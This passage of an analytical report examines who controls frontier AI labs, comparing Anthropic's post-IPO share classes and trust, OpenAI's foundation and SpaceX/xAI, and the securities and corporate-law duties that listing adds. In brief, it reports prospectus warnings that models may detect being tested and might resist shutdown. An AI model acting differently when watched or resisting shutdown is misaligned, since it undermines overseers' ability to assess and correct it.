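| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, and generally has no other vote | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
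| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few specified matters | No |

The general vote covers ordinary questions that go to shareholders, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

Anthropic has a single Class F share, which keeps 50.1% of the voting rights however many Class A shares the company issues (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Founders of other technology companies often hold shares with ten votes each and lose influence as they sell them, whereas Anthropic's founders do not. According to a CNBC report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, Anthropic told investors that these voting rights do not depend on the holders' economic stake, and described the structure as having no direct precedent among public companies.

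The founders decide how to use the share by majority vote inside Founder LLC, where each continuing founder has one vote. If there is no majority, the Class F votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A shareholders voted. Suppose that one of the seven founders has left, the other six split three against three, and Class A shareholders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%. The Class F votes then also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal passes. A split among the founders can therefore shift control of the general vote to ordinary shareholders.

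Class N shares keep large business partners out of the general vote. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, before counting the underwriters' extra shares. If they held ordinary shares, they would be the obvious allies for anyone challenging management. Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares, and so gain those votes, only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

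Press figures for the founders' stakes conflict, mainly because they measure different things. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, using figures from the prospectus, gives each founder about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the offering. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The prospectus lists between 237 million and 241 million shares for each founder after the offering, including some options and share units. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* puts total shares outstanding at 13.22 billion, so each founder owns about 1.8% of the company, and the seven together own about 12.7%.

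Financial Express gives two figures for Amodei's shares before the offering, 245 million in one article and 241 million in another. The higher figure includes 4.6 million shares that he can still vote but that belong to donor-advised funds, a type of charitable account.

Each founder's Class A shares carry about 1.6% of the general vote. Together with the Class F share, these give the seven founders about 61% of that vote with roughly an eighth of the stock.

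The founders are much more exposed to the share price than to shareholders' votes. At the issue price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, so a delay that cut the price by a tenth would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which carries a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, notes that the company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge reduces what they would personally lose, but a founder who cares about those charities still has a reason to want a high price.

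### Who chooses and removes the directors

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its trustees pursue Anthropic's public mission rather than looking after property for particular people, as the trustees of an ordinary trust do. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then to three, a majority, as time passed or the company raised more money.

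The board now has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, under rights that Zinner dates to February 2026, and shareholders elect the other three in the general vote. Because Founder LLC has a majority of the general vote, the founders can fill those three seats without other shareholders' support.

One of the trust's four board seats requires an additional approval. Without that seat, the trust and the founders have three directors each, so whoever gives the approval could deny the trust a new majority by withholding it. A close dispute might then depend on the vote of the seat's current occupant, or the board might split evenly if the seat were empty.

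The trust can remove the directors it elects. Anthropic tells investors that its structure could make it harder for shareholders to vote out the other directors, and Founder LLC's majority can defeat any attempt to do so. According to UA.News, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust elects a majority of the board, not because of the founders' votes. The trust has no claim on the company's profits, which is rare for the controlling holder of a listed company.

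A director elected by the trust owes legal duties to the company, not to the trust. A Class T director could therefore conclude that the trustees were wrong about a particular model and vote with the founders. The trustees' remedy would be to replace that director.

The trustees also choose their own successors, by majority vote and after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many. The trust has places for five trustees, but one was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. As Zinner describes the process, no shareholder or public authority takes part in the choice. That protects the trustees from investors, but it leaves the choice of new trustees to four people.

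Anthropic says the arrangements keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. In August 2026, Weinberg and Pau reported that one trustee, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests he acted improperly as a trustee, but trustees who can expect a senior job at the company they oversee have some reason to stay on good terms with its managers. A waiting period between the two roles would weaken that incentive.

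### Who can change the trust's powers

The trust would be a weak safeguard if the people it restrains could abolish it. Anthropic's charter has always allowed others to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could do so. Anthropic, which regarded the trust as an experiment that might need correction, called this a failsafe and planned to raise the required supermajority as the trust gained power.

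Fortune (2026) described the provision as a kill switch when Anthropic filed its draft registration in June. It reported on a paper that favoured Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but did not find that Anthropic had resolved the tension between mission and profit. The provision has a reasonable purpose, since trustees who answer to no one could also behave badly. How much protection the trust offers depends on who can gather enough votes to use the provision.

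Since the listing, the founders and the employees have been able to overrule management. In a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that the two groups together can overrule the trust. The employees' power to do this comes from the Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on special matters.

Mowshowitz adds that employees hold Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged nothing have few or no votes. The rule reduces the influence of people who want to get rich from the share price, but it does not necessarily favour caution. Early employees who became wealthy and gave much of their money away may be strongly loyal to the founders, and many may believe that Anthropic helps the world most by staying ahead of its rivals.

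The founders need employees' support for an override but not for ordinary votes. This gives employees some bargaining power in a dispute over safety, but only if they act together and only on matters the charter lists.

The founders' Class F share eventually expires, and the Class E shares, which carry the employees' special votes, expire with it. In Mowshowitz's reading, the trust will run the company once enough founders have left, but he expects the founders to keep control until well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates transformative AI. If the company's forecasts are right, the founders will therefore still be in charge when it makes its most dangerous decisions. If progress is slower, the trust may matter more than it does today, because both the founders' share and the employees' special votes will have expired.

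### Three disputes

A listed company with a cautious safety policy might attract an activist fund, an investor that buys a stake and campaigns for change. Suppose one wants Anthropic to release models faster. Judging by the founders' 3.2% stakes, Anthropic has about 7.4 billion Class A shares. A fund that bought a tenth of them at the issue price would spend about $61 billion and control 5% of the general vote. Even a buyer of every share sold in the IPO would control less than 8%.

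The founders therefore win because of the Class F share. The fund could not elect a director against their wishes or affect the four seats that belong to the trust. Its best chance would be if the founders could not agree, because their Class F votes would then follow those of the Class A shareholders. Even then, it could gain only three of the seven seats. The fund could also sell its shares, criticise the company in public or go to court, and a falling share price would hurt both founders and employees. These actions could put pressure on the company over a safety decision, but none would let the fund reverse it.

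The outcome of a dispute between the founders and the trust is harder to predict. Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trustees think it unsafe. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in its registration statement that neither the trust nor its trustees have authority over daily management or strategy, so the trustees cannot forbid the release. They can advise against it and ask the four directors they elected to stop it. If all four agree, they outvote the other three directors and the board can order management to wait.

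If one of the four disagrees, the trust has to replace that director, and management could release the model in the meantime. The board could still withdraw it, since Claude runs on servers rather than customers' computers, but by then users might have done the harm that worried the trustees. The 2023 charter gave the trustees advance notice of certain important board actions, but this helps only if the notice covers the decision in question and arrives early enough to act on.

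If the board blocks the release, the founders can also ask employees to help them override the trust. Under ordinary rules, a united board majority prevails over the founders, but the founders can override the trust if they win enough Class E votes. The outcome would depend largely on whether staff shared the trustees' view of the model. The employees who know most about its dangers might persuade their colleagues, but they could not count on doing so when the company was under pressure to release it.

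The trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive because, as NDTV Profit explains, it exercises its authority through the board. If the three directors whom the founders elected opposed his dismissal, all four Class T directors would have to vote for it. The trust could replace reluctant directors first, though the seat that needs additional approval would be an obstacle. Four willing directors would be enough, since the Class F share decides shareholder votes but has no effect on board votes.

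If Anthropic's trust overruled management, its decision might not last. The remaining founders would still control the general vote, and they could try to enlist employees to strip the trust of its powers. Staff could also threaten to resign, whatever the charter says. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to remove Sam Altman in 2023 but took him back within days. To change Anthropic's leadership, the trust would need the support of a large part of the workforce as well as four votes on the board.

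### OpenAI: a nonprofit and two attorneys general

OpenAI puts more formal power in a single body. Until October 2025, its nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary that limited how much investors could earn. A recapitalisation that month turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which made it easier to raise money and eventually to list. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, and Microsoft held about 27%. Later funding rounds have changed these proportions, but the Foundation's control over the board does not depend on the size of its stake.

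The change needed the acquiescence of two public officials. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities there. They agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation after OpenAI gave a series of undertakings. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, set out the main ones in her statement of no objection:

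- The Foundation alone appoints the directors of the for-profit company, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation, and it can require changes to a model or halt its release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
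- OpenAI gives the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The second undertaking is stricter than the balancing duty of Anthropic's directors, because OpenAI's directors have promised to ignore profit when they decide a safety question. But someone must first decide whether it is a safety question. A tester could see a choice between two launch dates as a safety matter, while the finance department sees it as a commercial one.

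The three disputes would be simpler to resolve at OpenAI. An activist investor could not elect directors, so the Foundation, which appoints them, would prevail. If managers wanted to release a model that the Safety and Security Committee thought dangerous, the committee could stop them without first replacing any directors. This is OpenAI's clearest advantage over Anthropic, whose trust must work through directors. If the Foundation wanted a new chief executive, it could appoint directors who would dismiss the current one.

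The Foundation's independence in using these powers is limited because mostly the same people decide what the company should do and whether the Foundation should object. When the recapitalisation took effect, the two boards had almost the same members, including Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. He sat only on the Foundation's board but had the right to observe the company board's meetings. OpenAI undertook to have, within a year, at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board.

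An attorney general can supply outside pressure that a self-appointing board lacks, but the officials who accepted the undertakings could also agree to relax them. A critic quoted by Fortune in June said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the officials to modify the October 2025 agreement should its structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he said. OpenAI has since postponed its IPO and no longer has an immediate reason to ask, but a new attempt to list in 2027 would give it one again.

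Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce its original purpose, claiming that Altman and others had abandoned the charitable mission he had paid for. OpenAI replied that he was trying to hinder a competitor of his own company, xAI. The case went to trial in 2026, but the Foundation still appoints the company's board, as the recapitalisation provided. The case illustrates a weakness of private enforcement, since a person with the money and motive to sue may own a rival.

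### SpaceX: one controlling shareholder

Musk controls SpaceX and is also its chief executive. Comparing the two 2026 listings in a report carried by The Straits Times, Reuters wrote that SpaceX's IPO concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic's structure spreads it beyond Amodei to his co-founders. SpaceX has no body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation that could appoint directors on behalf of a public mission.

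Musk would therefore decide the first two disputes at SpaceX. An activist fund that wanted xAI to release Grok models faster would need his agreement, as would shareholders who wanted more testing. A director or safety specialist who opposed a release could argue with him but could not win a shareholder vote against him. The third dispute hardly arises, because Musk can decide who sits on the board that would have to remove him.

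xAI once had a legal form closer to its competitors'. Musk set it up in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but by May 2024 it had given up that status, as CNBC reported more than a year later. The episode is a warning about how much weight to give the form itself. Where one person controls the votes, he can adopt a public purpose and drop it again without persuading anyone else, and the public may not notice for some time.

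xAI's position within a larger group gives Musk additional freedom. Revenue from rockets and satellites could help xAI wait for a model to become safer, or let it ignore people who ask it to wait. SpaceX's voting structure leaves that choice to one man's judgement.

### Protecting a mission or protecting its founders

Anthropic justifies founder control by citing the short-term pressure that Stein described. In the draft that Reuters saw, the company calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." It also warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests over the short, medium or long term. NDTV Profit notes a similar warning about the company's legal form, under which Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities even if near-term shareholder value suffers.

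These warnings are some evidence that Anthropic would put safety ahead of profit. An investor who bought shares after reading them has a weaker complaint when Anthropic delays a model, so directors have less to fear from choosing safety. But lawyers include such passages to protect a company from later claims, and warning that it may give up profit does not commit the company to doing so. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus as a whole suggests the opposite. In his reading, Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company to investors.

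Insulating management from investors could also protect harmful practices, because shareholders do not always ask for speed. Reuters cites Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. For years, activist shareholders raised concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Shareholders with real power might have forced a change earlier. The same could happen at a lab whose founders underestimated a danger that pension funds or insurers took seriously.

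Founder control therefore makes a company safer only if the founders are more careful than the investors they exclude. The seven founders of Anthropic have a better claim to this than most. They left OpenAI together, have stayed united for more than five years and have pledged to give away most of their wealth. These facts are evidence of their motives, but a group that has agreed for so long may share blind spots. The founders expect their company to suffer if it falls behind, and their voting majority protects decisions based on that belief as effectively as decisions based on concern for safety.

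In an announcement about Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Mowshowitz is sceptical, because the trust looks to him like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Several of the people around it fit that view. Anthropic emphasised Bernanke's experience of economic disruption and Cuéllar's of law and geopolitics. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board.

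Such people could be very useful. Narasimhan runs a company in an industry where regulators can refuse a product for lack of evidence, and a former central banker has some experience of making unpopular decisions. But to challenge a release, directors and trustees must understand why a test might have missed something. Without their own specialists, they would rely on information from the managers they are meant to check. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, records an earlier, harsher version of this criticism. It describes the trust and board as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and objects that at least one director chosen by the trust had no visible focus on catastrophic risk.

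Anthropic can answer that it seeks trustees with expertise in AI safety, as well as in national security, public policy and social enterprise. The listing has also weakened one part of the criticism, because the prospectus made the voting arrangements public and the Class F share denied outside shareholders control. Doubt remains about the trust's independence from the founders, which the listing reduced.

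*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, raises a different doubt, about whether structures such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic can resist pressure to put profit first over time. Its title borrows a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that a company with socially minded owners can drift towards pure profit-seeking even if most of them would prefer otherwise. Votes are only one source of that pressure, because a lab also needs engineers whose pay includes shares, and suppliers of the chips and data centres that run its models.

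Anthropic's Class N shares do not limit this second kind of influence. Zinner points out that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to press for a decision. But a supplier would have little need to threaten Anthropic if managers already knew how much a delay would cost under the contracts.

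A board that controls the shareholder vote can refuse a government's demand without fear of losing its seats, but it can't use a charter to overrule federal law. Early in 2026 the US Department of War suggested that it could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bercea notes that Anthropic lists the dispute among the risks in its registration statement.

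## Legal duties that come with listed shares

Shareholders who cannot outvote Anthropic's founders can still sue the company. This is a reason to hope that stock market listings will strengthen safety commitments, since a lab can lose money in court if investors relied on its false statements about safety. The lab is much less likely to lose money over a promise that it made sincerely and later dropped.

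### Duties that exist before a listing

Private companies may not lie to their investors either. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers any sale of securities. In 2018 the SEC used it against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million with false claims about its technology. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, whether or not the company is listed. Directors of private companies also owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders.

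A lab can accept binding safety obligations without listing its shares. OpenAI gave undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about a year before it postponed its IPO, and they still apply. Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025) summarises them.

A listing adds stricter liability for the prospectus, regular reports that the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify, and federal protection for some whistleblowers. It also greatly increases the number of people who can sue.

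### Misleading statements in a prospectus and afterwards

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement contains a materially false statement or leaves out a required material fact. "Material" means important to a reasonable investor. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

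Suppose Anthropic had falsely stated in its prospectus that it tested every model for a certain danger, and the shares fell from the $83 issue price to $60 when the truth came out. Investors who bought in the IPO could claim up to $23 a share. If they still held all 1.127 billion shares, their claims could total about $26 billion. Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that part of the fall had another cause, such as a general drop in technology shares.

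Section 11 claims are harder for investors who buy on the exchange, because they must trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. The US Supreme Court confirmed this requirement in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Anthropic's existing holders could sell from the first trading day, so many buyers may be unable to show where their shares came from. The claims also expire no later than three years after the offering.

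Investors who sue over later statements, such as those in annual reports and speeches, mainly rely on Rule 10b-5. They must show that the company made a false or misleading statement knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. In an active market, courts presume that buyers relied on the share price and that the price reflected the company's public statements. This lets thousands of investors sue together without each having to prove they read the statement. Investors in a private company, who negotiate their purchases separately, seldom have that advantage.

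The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* in 2024 that silence alone is not enough for a Rule 10b-5 claim of this kind. A lab that publishes little about its testing is therefore exposed to fewer such claims than one that describes its tests in detail.

Investors rarely win lawsuits over vague assurances. Judges call such statements puffery, meaning they are too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna, which had assured investors in general terms that it took legal compliance seriously. A suit over an AI lab's statement that "we are committed to safety" would probably fail for the same reason.

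The coal company Massey Energy made a more specific claim, telling investors that its rate of lost-time injuries was better than the industry average. After an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders alleged that its safety claims were misleading. A judge let the case proceed, and Massey's new owner settled it for $265 million. The closest equivalent at an AI lab would be a claim that its safeguards block a certain share of dangerous requests, or that it completed a named test before release.

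Investors have more difficulty challenging a company's promise about the future than a figure it reported, because breaking a promise does not make the original statement false. They must show that the company never meant to keep the promise or hid facts that made it misleading. For example, if a lab promises to pause under certain conditions and sincerely changes its mind two years later, its original statement was still true.

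### What Anthropic's warnings disclose

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them. Anthropic's section was about twice as long as a share of the document, but length is a poor measure of how serious the risks are or how honestly a company discloses them.

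A company that has described a risk clearly can defend itself against a later lawsuit by pointing out that investors knew about it. A 1995 law protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. It does not cover IPOs, but courts have developed a similar principle that does. The protection is weaker if a company presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had reported no material change in its risks after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

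That ruling came from the court that covers California, where Anthropic is based, and it gives the company a reason to include real events in its warnings. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets in September 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* adds that the company cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous AI can do. The threat of liability probably did improve disclosure in this case.

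The most useful warnings contain facts that an investor or regulator could act on. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic said in the September draft that models' possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also says that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and may fail to recognise capabilities it should restrict. It acknowledges the conflict between safety and money too, admitting that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", in a passage quoted by The New Republic.

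Two other passages bear on whether Anthropic will keep its commitments under pressure. Mowshowitz interprets the first to mean that the company will accept embedded outside evaluators even if other labs do not, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. An investor would therefore have little basis for complaining later that Anthropic had not slowed down alone. In *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the Greek outlet newmoney reports a warning that competition, senior departures or very fast growth could pull the company away from its mission. Anthropic thus acknowledges several of the pressures that worry outsiders, but presents them as threats to its culture and business rather than to the public.

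Other sentences mainly limit liability. Anthropic gives the best-known warning, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", without saying how likely it thinks this is or which of its own models it has in mind. The statement that an incident "could adversely affect our business" is similarly uninformative, because it would be true of almost any company. The reference to models that might "resist shutdown", quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, is more informative because it describes a specific behaviour that Anthropic's own researchers have studied, but readers also need to know how often it occurs and in which models.

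CBS News quotes Anthropic as saying that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* adds that Anthropic uses its terms of service to limit its liability for what its models do. If these limits hold up in court, Anthropic would pay less of the cost of an accident and victims would pay more, so the company would have less financial reason to wait for more testing.

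Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive", but the draft gives investors no figure for what it spends on this work, as Hindustan Times noted. Earlier in September, the company had said elsewhere that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. If it published a figure like this regularly, shareholders could see whether safety work shrinks when money is short.

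### The board's duty to watch for critical risks

Shareholders can also sue over what directors failed to do. In a derivative suit, a shareholder brings a claim on behalf of the company, usually against its directors, and any money recovered goes to the company. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI because they are incorporated there, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring important risks and to respond to serious warnings. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case.

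For years such claims almost always failed, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them more credible. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, obtained board records and alleged that managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but that the directors had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, reasoning that the board had to make some effort to monitor food safety because it was essential to a company that made only ice cream. The parties later settled for $60 million.

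Blue Bell was not listed on an exchange, so the oversight duty does not begin with a lab's IPO. A listing mainly adds shareholders who might enforce it, including pension funds with experience of such cases.

Pension funds led the case against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. They alleged that before the crashes the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss it regularly and had no way to receive employees' safety complaints. They also alleged that the board delayed its own investigation after the first crash. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that these allegations were enough for the main claims against the directors to proceed. The parties settled that November for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

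Neither case reached a trial, so no court found that the directors had broken their duty. The payment was only about 1% of what Boeing expected the grounding to cost, and the directors paid none of it. The case may have changed boards' behaviour mainly through embarrassment and by showing what records a court would want to see.

Anthropic has taken the most obvious precaution, a board committee on safety and risk. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. If such a committee meets regularly, receives test results and records its questions, a suit like the one against Boeing's directors would be very hard to win, even if the committee made a serious mistake. Directors are liable under this duty if they do not try to monitor a risk, but they may decide, after looking at the evidence, that the risk is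 worth taking.

Judges have applied the duty mainly to breaches of the law. Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed safety regulations, while a frontier safety policy is largely a set of rules the company writes for itself, except where recent state laws make parts of it binding. A board that ignored a breach of its own policy would look careless, but shareholders would find it harder to prove bad faith than if the company had also broken the law.

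SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so Delaware corporate law no longer governs it. Under a 2025 Texas law, a listed company can block derivative suits from shareholders who own less than a set share of its stock, up to 3%. At SpaceX's IPO valuation, a 3% holding would cost about $53 billion.

### Enforcing the public benefit duty

Only shareholders with enough stock can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for ignoring its public purpose; members of the public cannot. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* gives the threshold as 2% of the shares or a holding worth $2 million, and notes that investors can combine their holdings to reach it.

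The $2 million alternative applies only to listed companies, so Anthropic's IPO greatly lowered the threshold. When private investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion, and only its biggest backers could have met the threshold. Now about 24,000 shares, worth $2 million at the issue price, are enough. A small foundation or a group of employees who care about safety might already own that many shares or could buy them.

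Shareholders who sue may struggle to win, because Delaware law protects directors of public benefit corporations who make an informed decision, have no conflict of interest and do not choose something that no sensible person would approve. The first ruling on these directors' duties came only on 29 July 2026, 13 years after Delaware created this type of company. Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues describe it in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

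The case, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower, a company that lends to international students and was running out of cash. Two lenders offered $20 million in return for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each. According to The National Law Review's *Delaware Court Confirms- PBC Directors Need Not Maximize Shareholder Value*, investors had valued the shares at $15.50 in 2021, and the conversion would have given the lenders about 85% of the company. Other shareholders sued because they thought the directors should have obtained a better price.

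The court dismissed the case. It held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to seek the highest price when control changes hands, although directors of an ordinary company generally do. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies To PBCs* explains that three independent directors had reviewed the deal with their own lawyers and a financial adviser. The shareholders alleged that the search for alternatives was inadequate, but could not show that the directors were uninformed.

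Under the ruling, an AI lab's board that takes advice and follows a careful procedure is well protected against investors who want faster growth or more caution. The protection is equally strong whether the board delays a profitable model or releases a risky one. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so the founders' large holdings would not remove the protection.

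Such suits are rare partly because few people have a reason to bring them. Most shareholders benefit when a company favours profit, and those who object can sell their shares more cheaply than they can sue. Large payments, which attract lawyers to securities cases, are also unlikely. In NDTV's *Why OpenAI Plans Transition To Public Benefit Corporation* (2024), law professor Ann Lipton said the legal form "doesn't actually have any real enforcement power behind it". The lower threshold after a listing lets many more people sue, but her criticism still largely holds.

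### Employees who report problems

Employees usually know that a safety statement is false before shareholders do. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules. It covers reports to managers as well as to the government, and applies to subsidiaries such as xAI and to many contractors.

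A dismissed employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can go to federal court if the department does not decide within another 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement and lost pay. Companies cannot force these disputes into private arbitration. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, employees do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that their report contributed to the dismissal. The employer can still win by showing clearly that it would have dismissed them even without the report.

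Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect people for raising safety concerns as such. If a tester warns that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Act probably does not apply, because the warning is about public safety. It probably does apply if the tester reports that the company told investors it had tested for this danger when it had not, because that is possible securities fraud. A specialist who wants protection therefore has to connect the danger to something the company told investors, which is easier when the company's public statements are specific.

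This is still a gain from listing. Johnson, Schwab and Koval's findings on workplace injuries suggest that companies become safer when staff can object without losing their jobs. But employees at private labs can also report securities violations to the SEC, which pays rewards in large cases, and state laws protect many reports of illegal conduct.

### A weaker policy and no accident

The value of these duties depends on how they apply to an ordinary case. Suppose a lab that is a listed Delaware public benefit corporation removes a promise to pause training under certain conditions. It announces the change, its board approves it after hearing from safety staff, and no accident follows. The table compares this lab with one that keeps the promise on paper but secretly ignores it.

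| Possible claimant | Promise openly removed | Promise secretly ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Investor who bought in the IPO | No claim, unless the prospectus was misleading at the time | A claim if the prospectus was already false and the investor has lost money |
| Investor who bought later | No claim, because the company told the truth | A claim if executives knew and the price falls when the truth emerges |
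| Shareholder suing over oversight | Almost no chance, since the board considered the change and the company lost nothing | A better chance if directors ignored warnings and the company suffers a loss |
| Holder of $2 million in shares suing over the public benefit | Allowed to sue, but likely to lose against informed directors | A better chance if the directors never considered the public interest |
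| Employee dismissed for objecting | Probably no Sarbanes-Oxley claim | Probably protected after reporting that investors were misled |
| Member of the public | No claim under these laws | No claim under these laws, though a regulator could act on deception |

If a listed lab openly drops a safety commitment, nobody has a strong claim against it. The share price might even rise, because investors would expect faster releases. The law makes it riskier for a listed lab to lie about its safety commitments but does not require the lab to keep them. It may also encourage labs to write vaguer policies, since investors can more easily sue over a promise with dates and figures than over a statement of good intentions.

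OpenAI is a partial exception, although it is not listed. CNA reports that its rule that directors must ignore profit on safety questions is also part of its certificate of incorporation. A board that removed a safety promise to raise revenue would therefore violate that certificate, and the attorneys general could object. Those restrictions are stronger than any that a stock market listing adds.

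### Lawsuits against AI developers so far

Investors have sued many companies over AI, but mostly for exaggerating its commercial benefits. The Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites Cornerstone Research's count of AI-related securities class actions: seven in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. None of the cases it describes concerns a frontier lab's safety policy. Investors accused Apple, for example, of promoting a better Siri before it worked, and Oracle of making misleading statements about its AI spending.

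Courts have dismissed many of these suits. In one case against the software company C3.ai, a judge rejected the fraud claims and left only a narrow claim about its IPO documents, for which liability is stricter. The case closest to a safety claim involves Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based weapons detectors. Investors said it had overstated how well the detectors worked, and in April 2026 it sought approval for a $15 million settlement. Private suits matter more now because, as The Legal 500 notes, the SEC has become less active against exaggerated claims about AI.

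Shareholders have also challenged how founders keep control. According to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*, Meta's investors sued to block a share restructuring that they say would let Mark Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock without losing control. The suit does not concern the safety of Meta's models.

Customers and campaigners, on the other hand, have already sued the labs over the pace of AI development. In September 2026, four subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Competition law could make a joint safety commitment riskier than a separate one, even though labs say competition makes it so hard to slow down alone.

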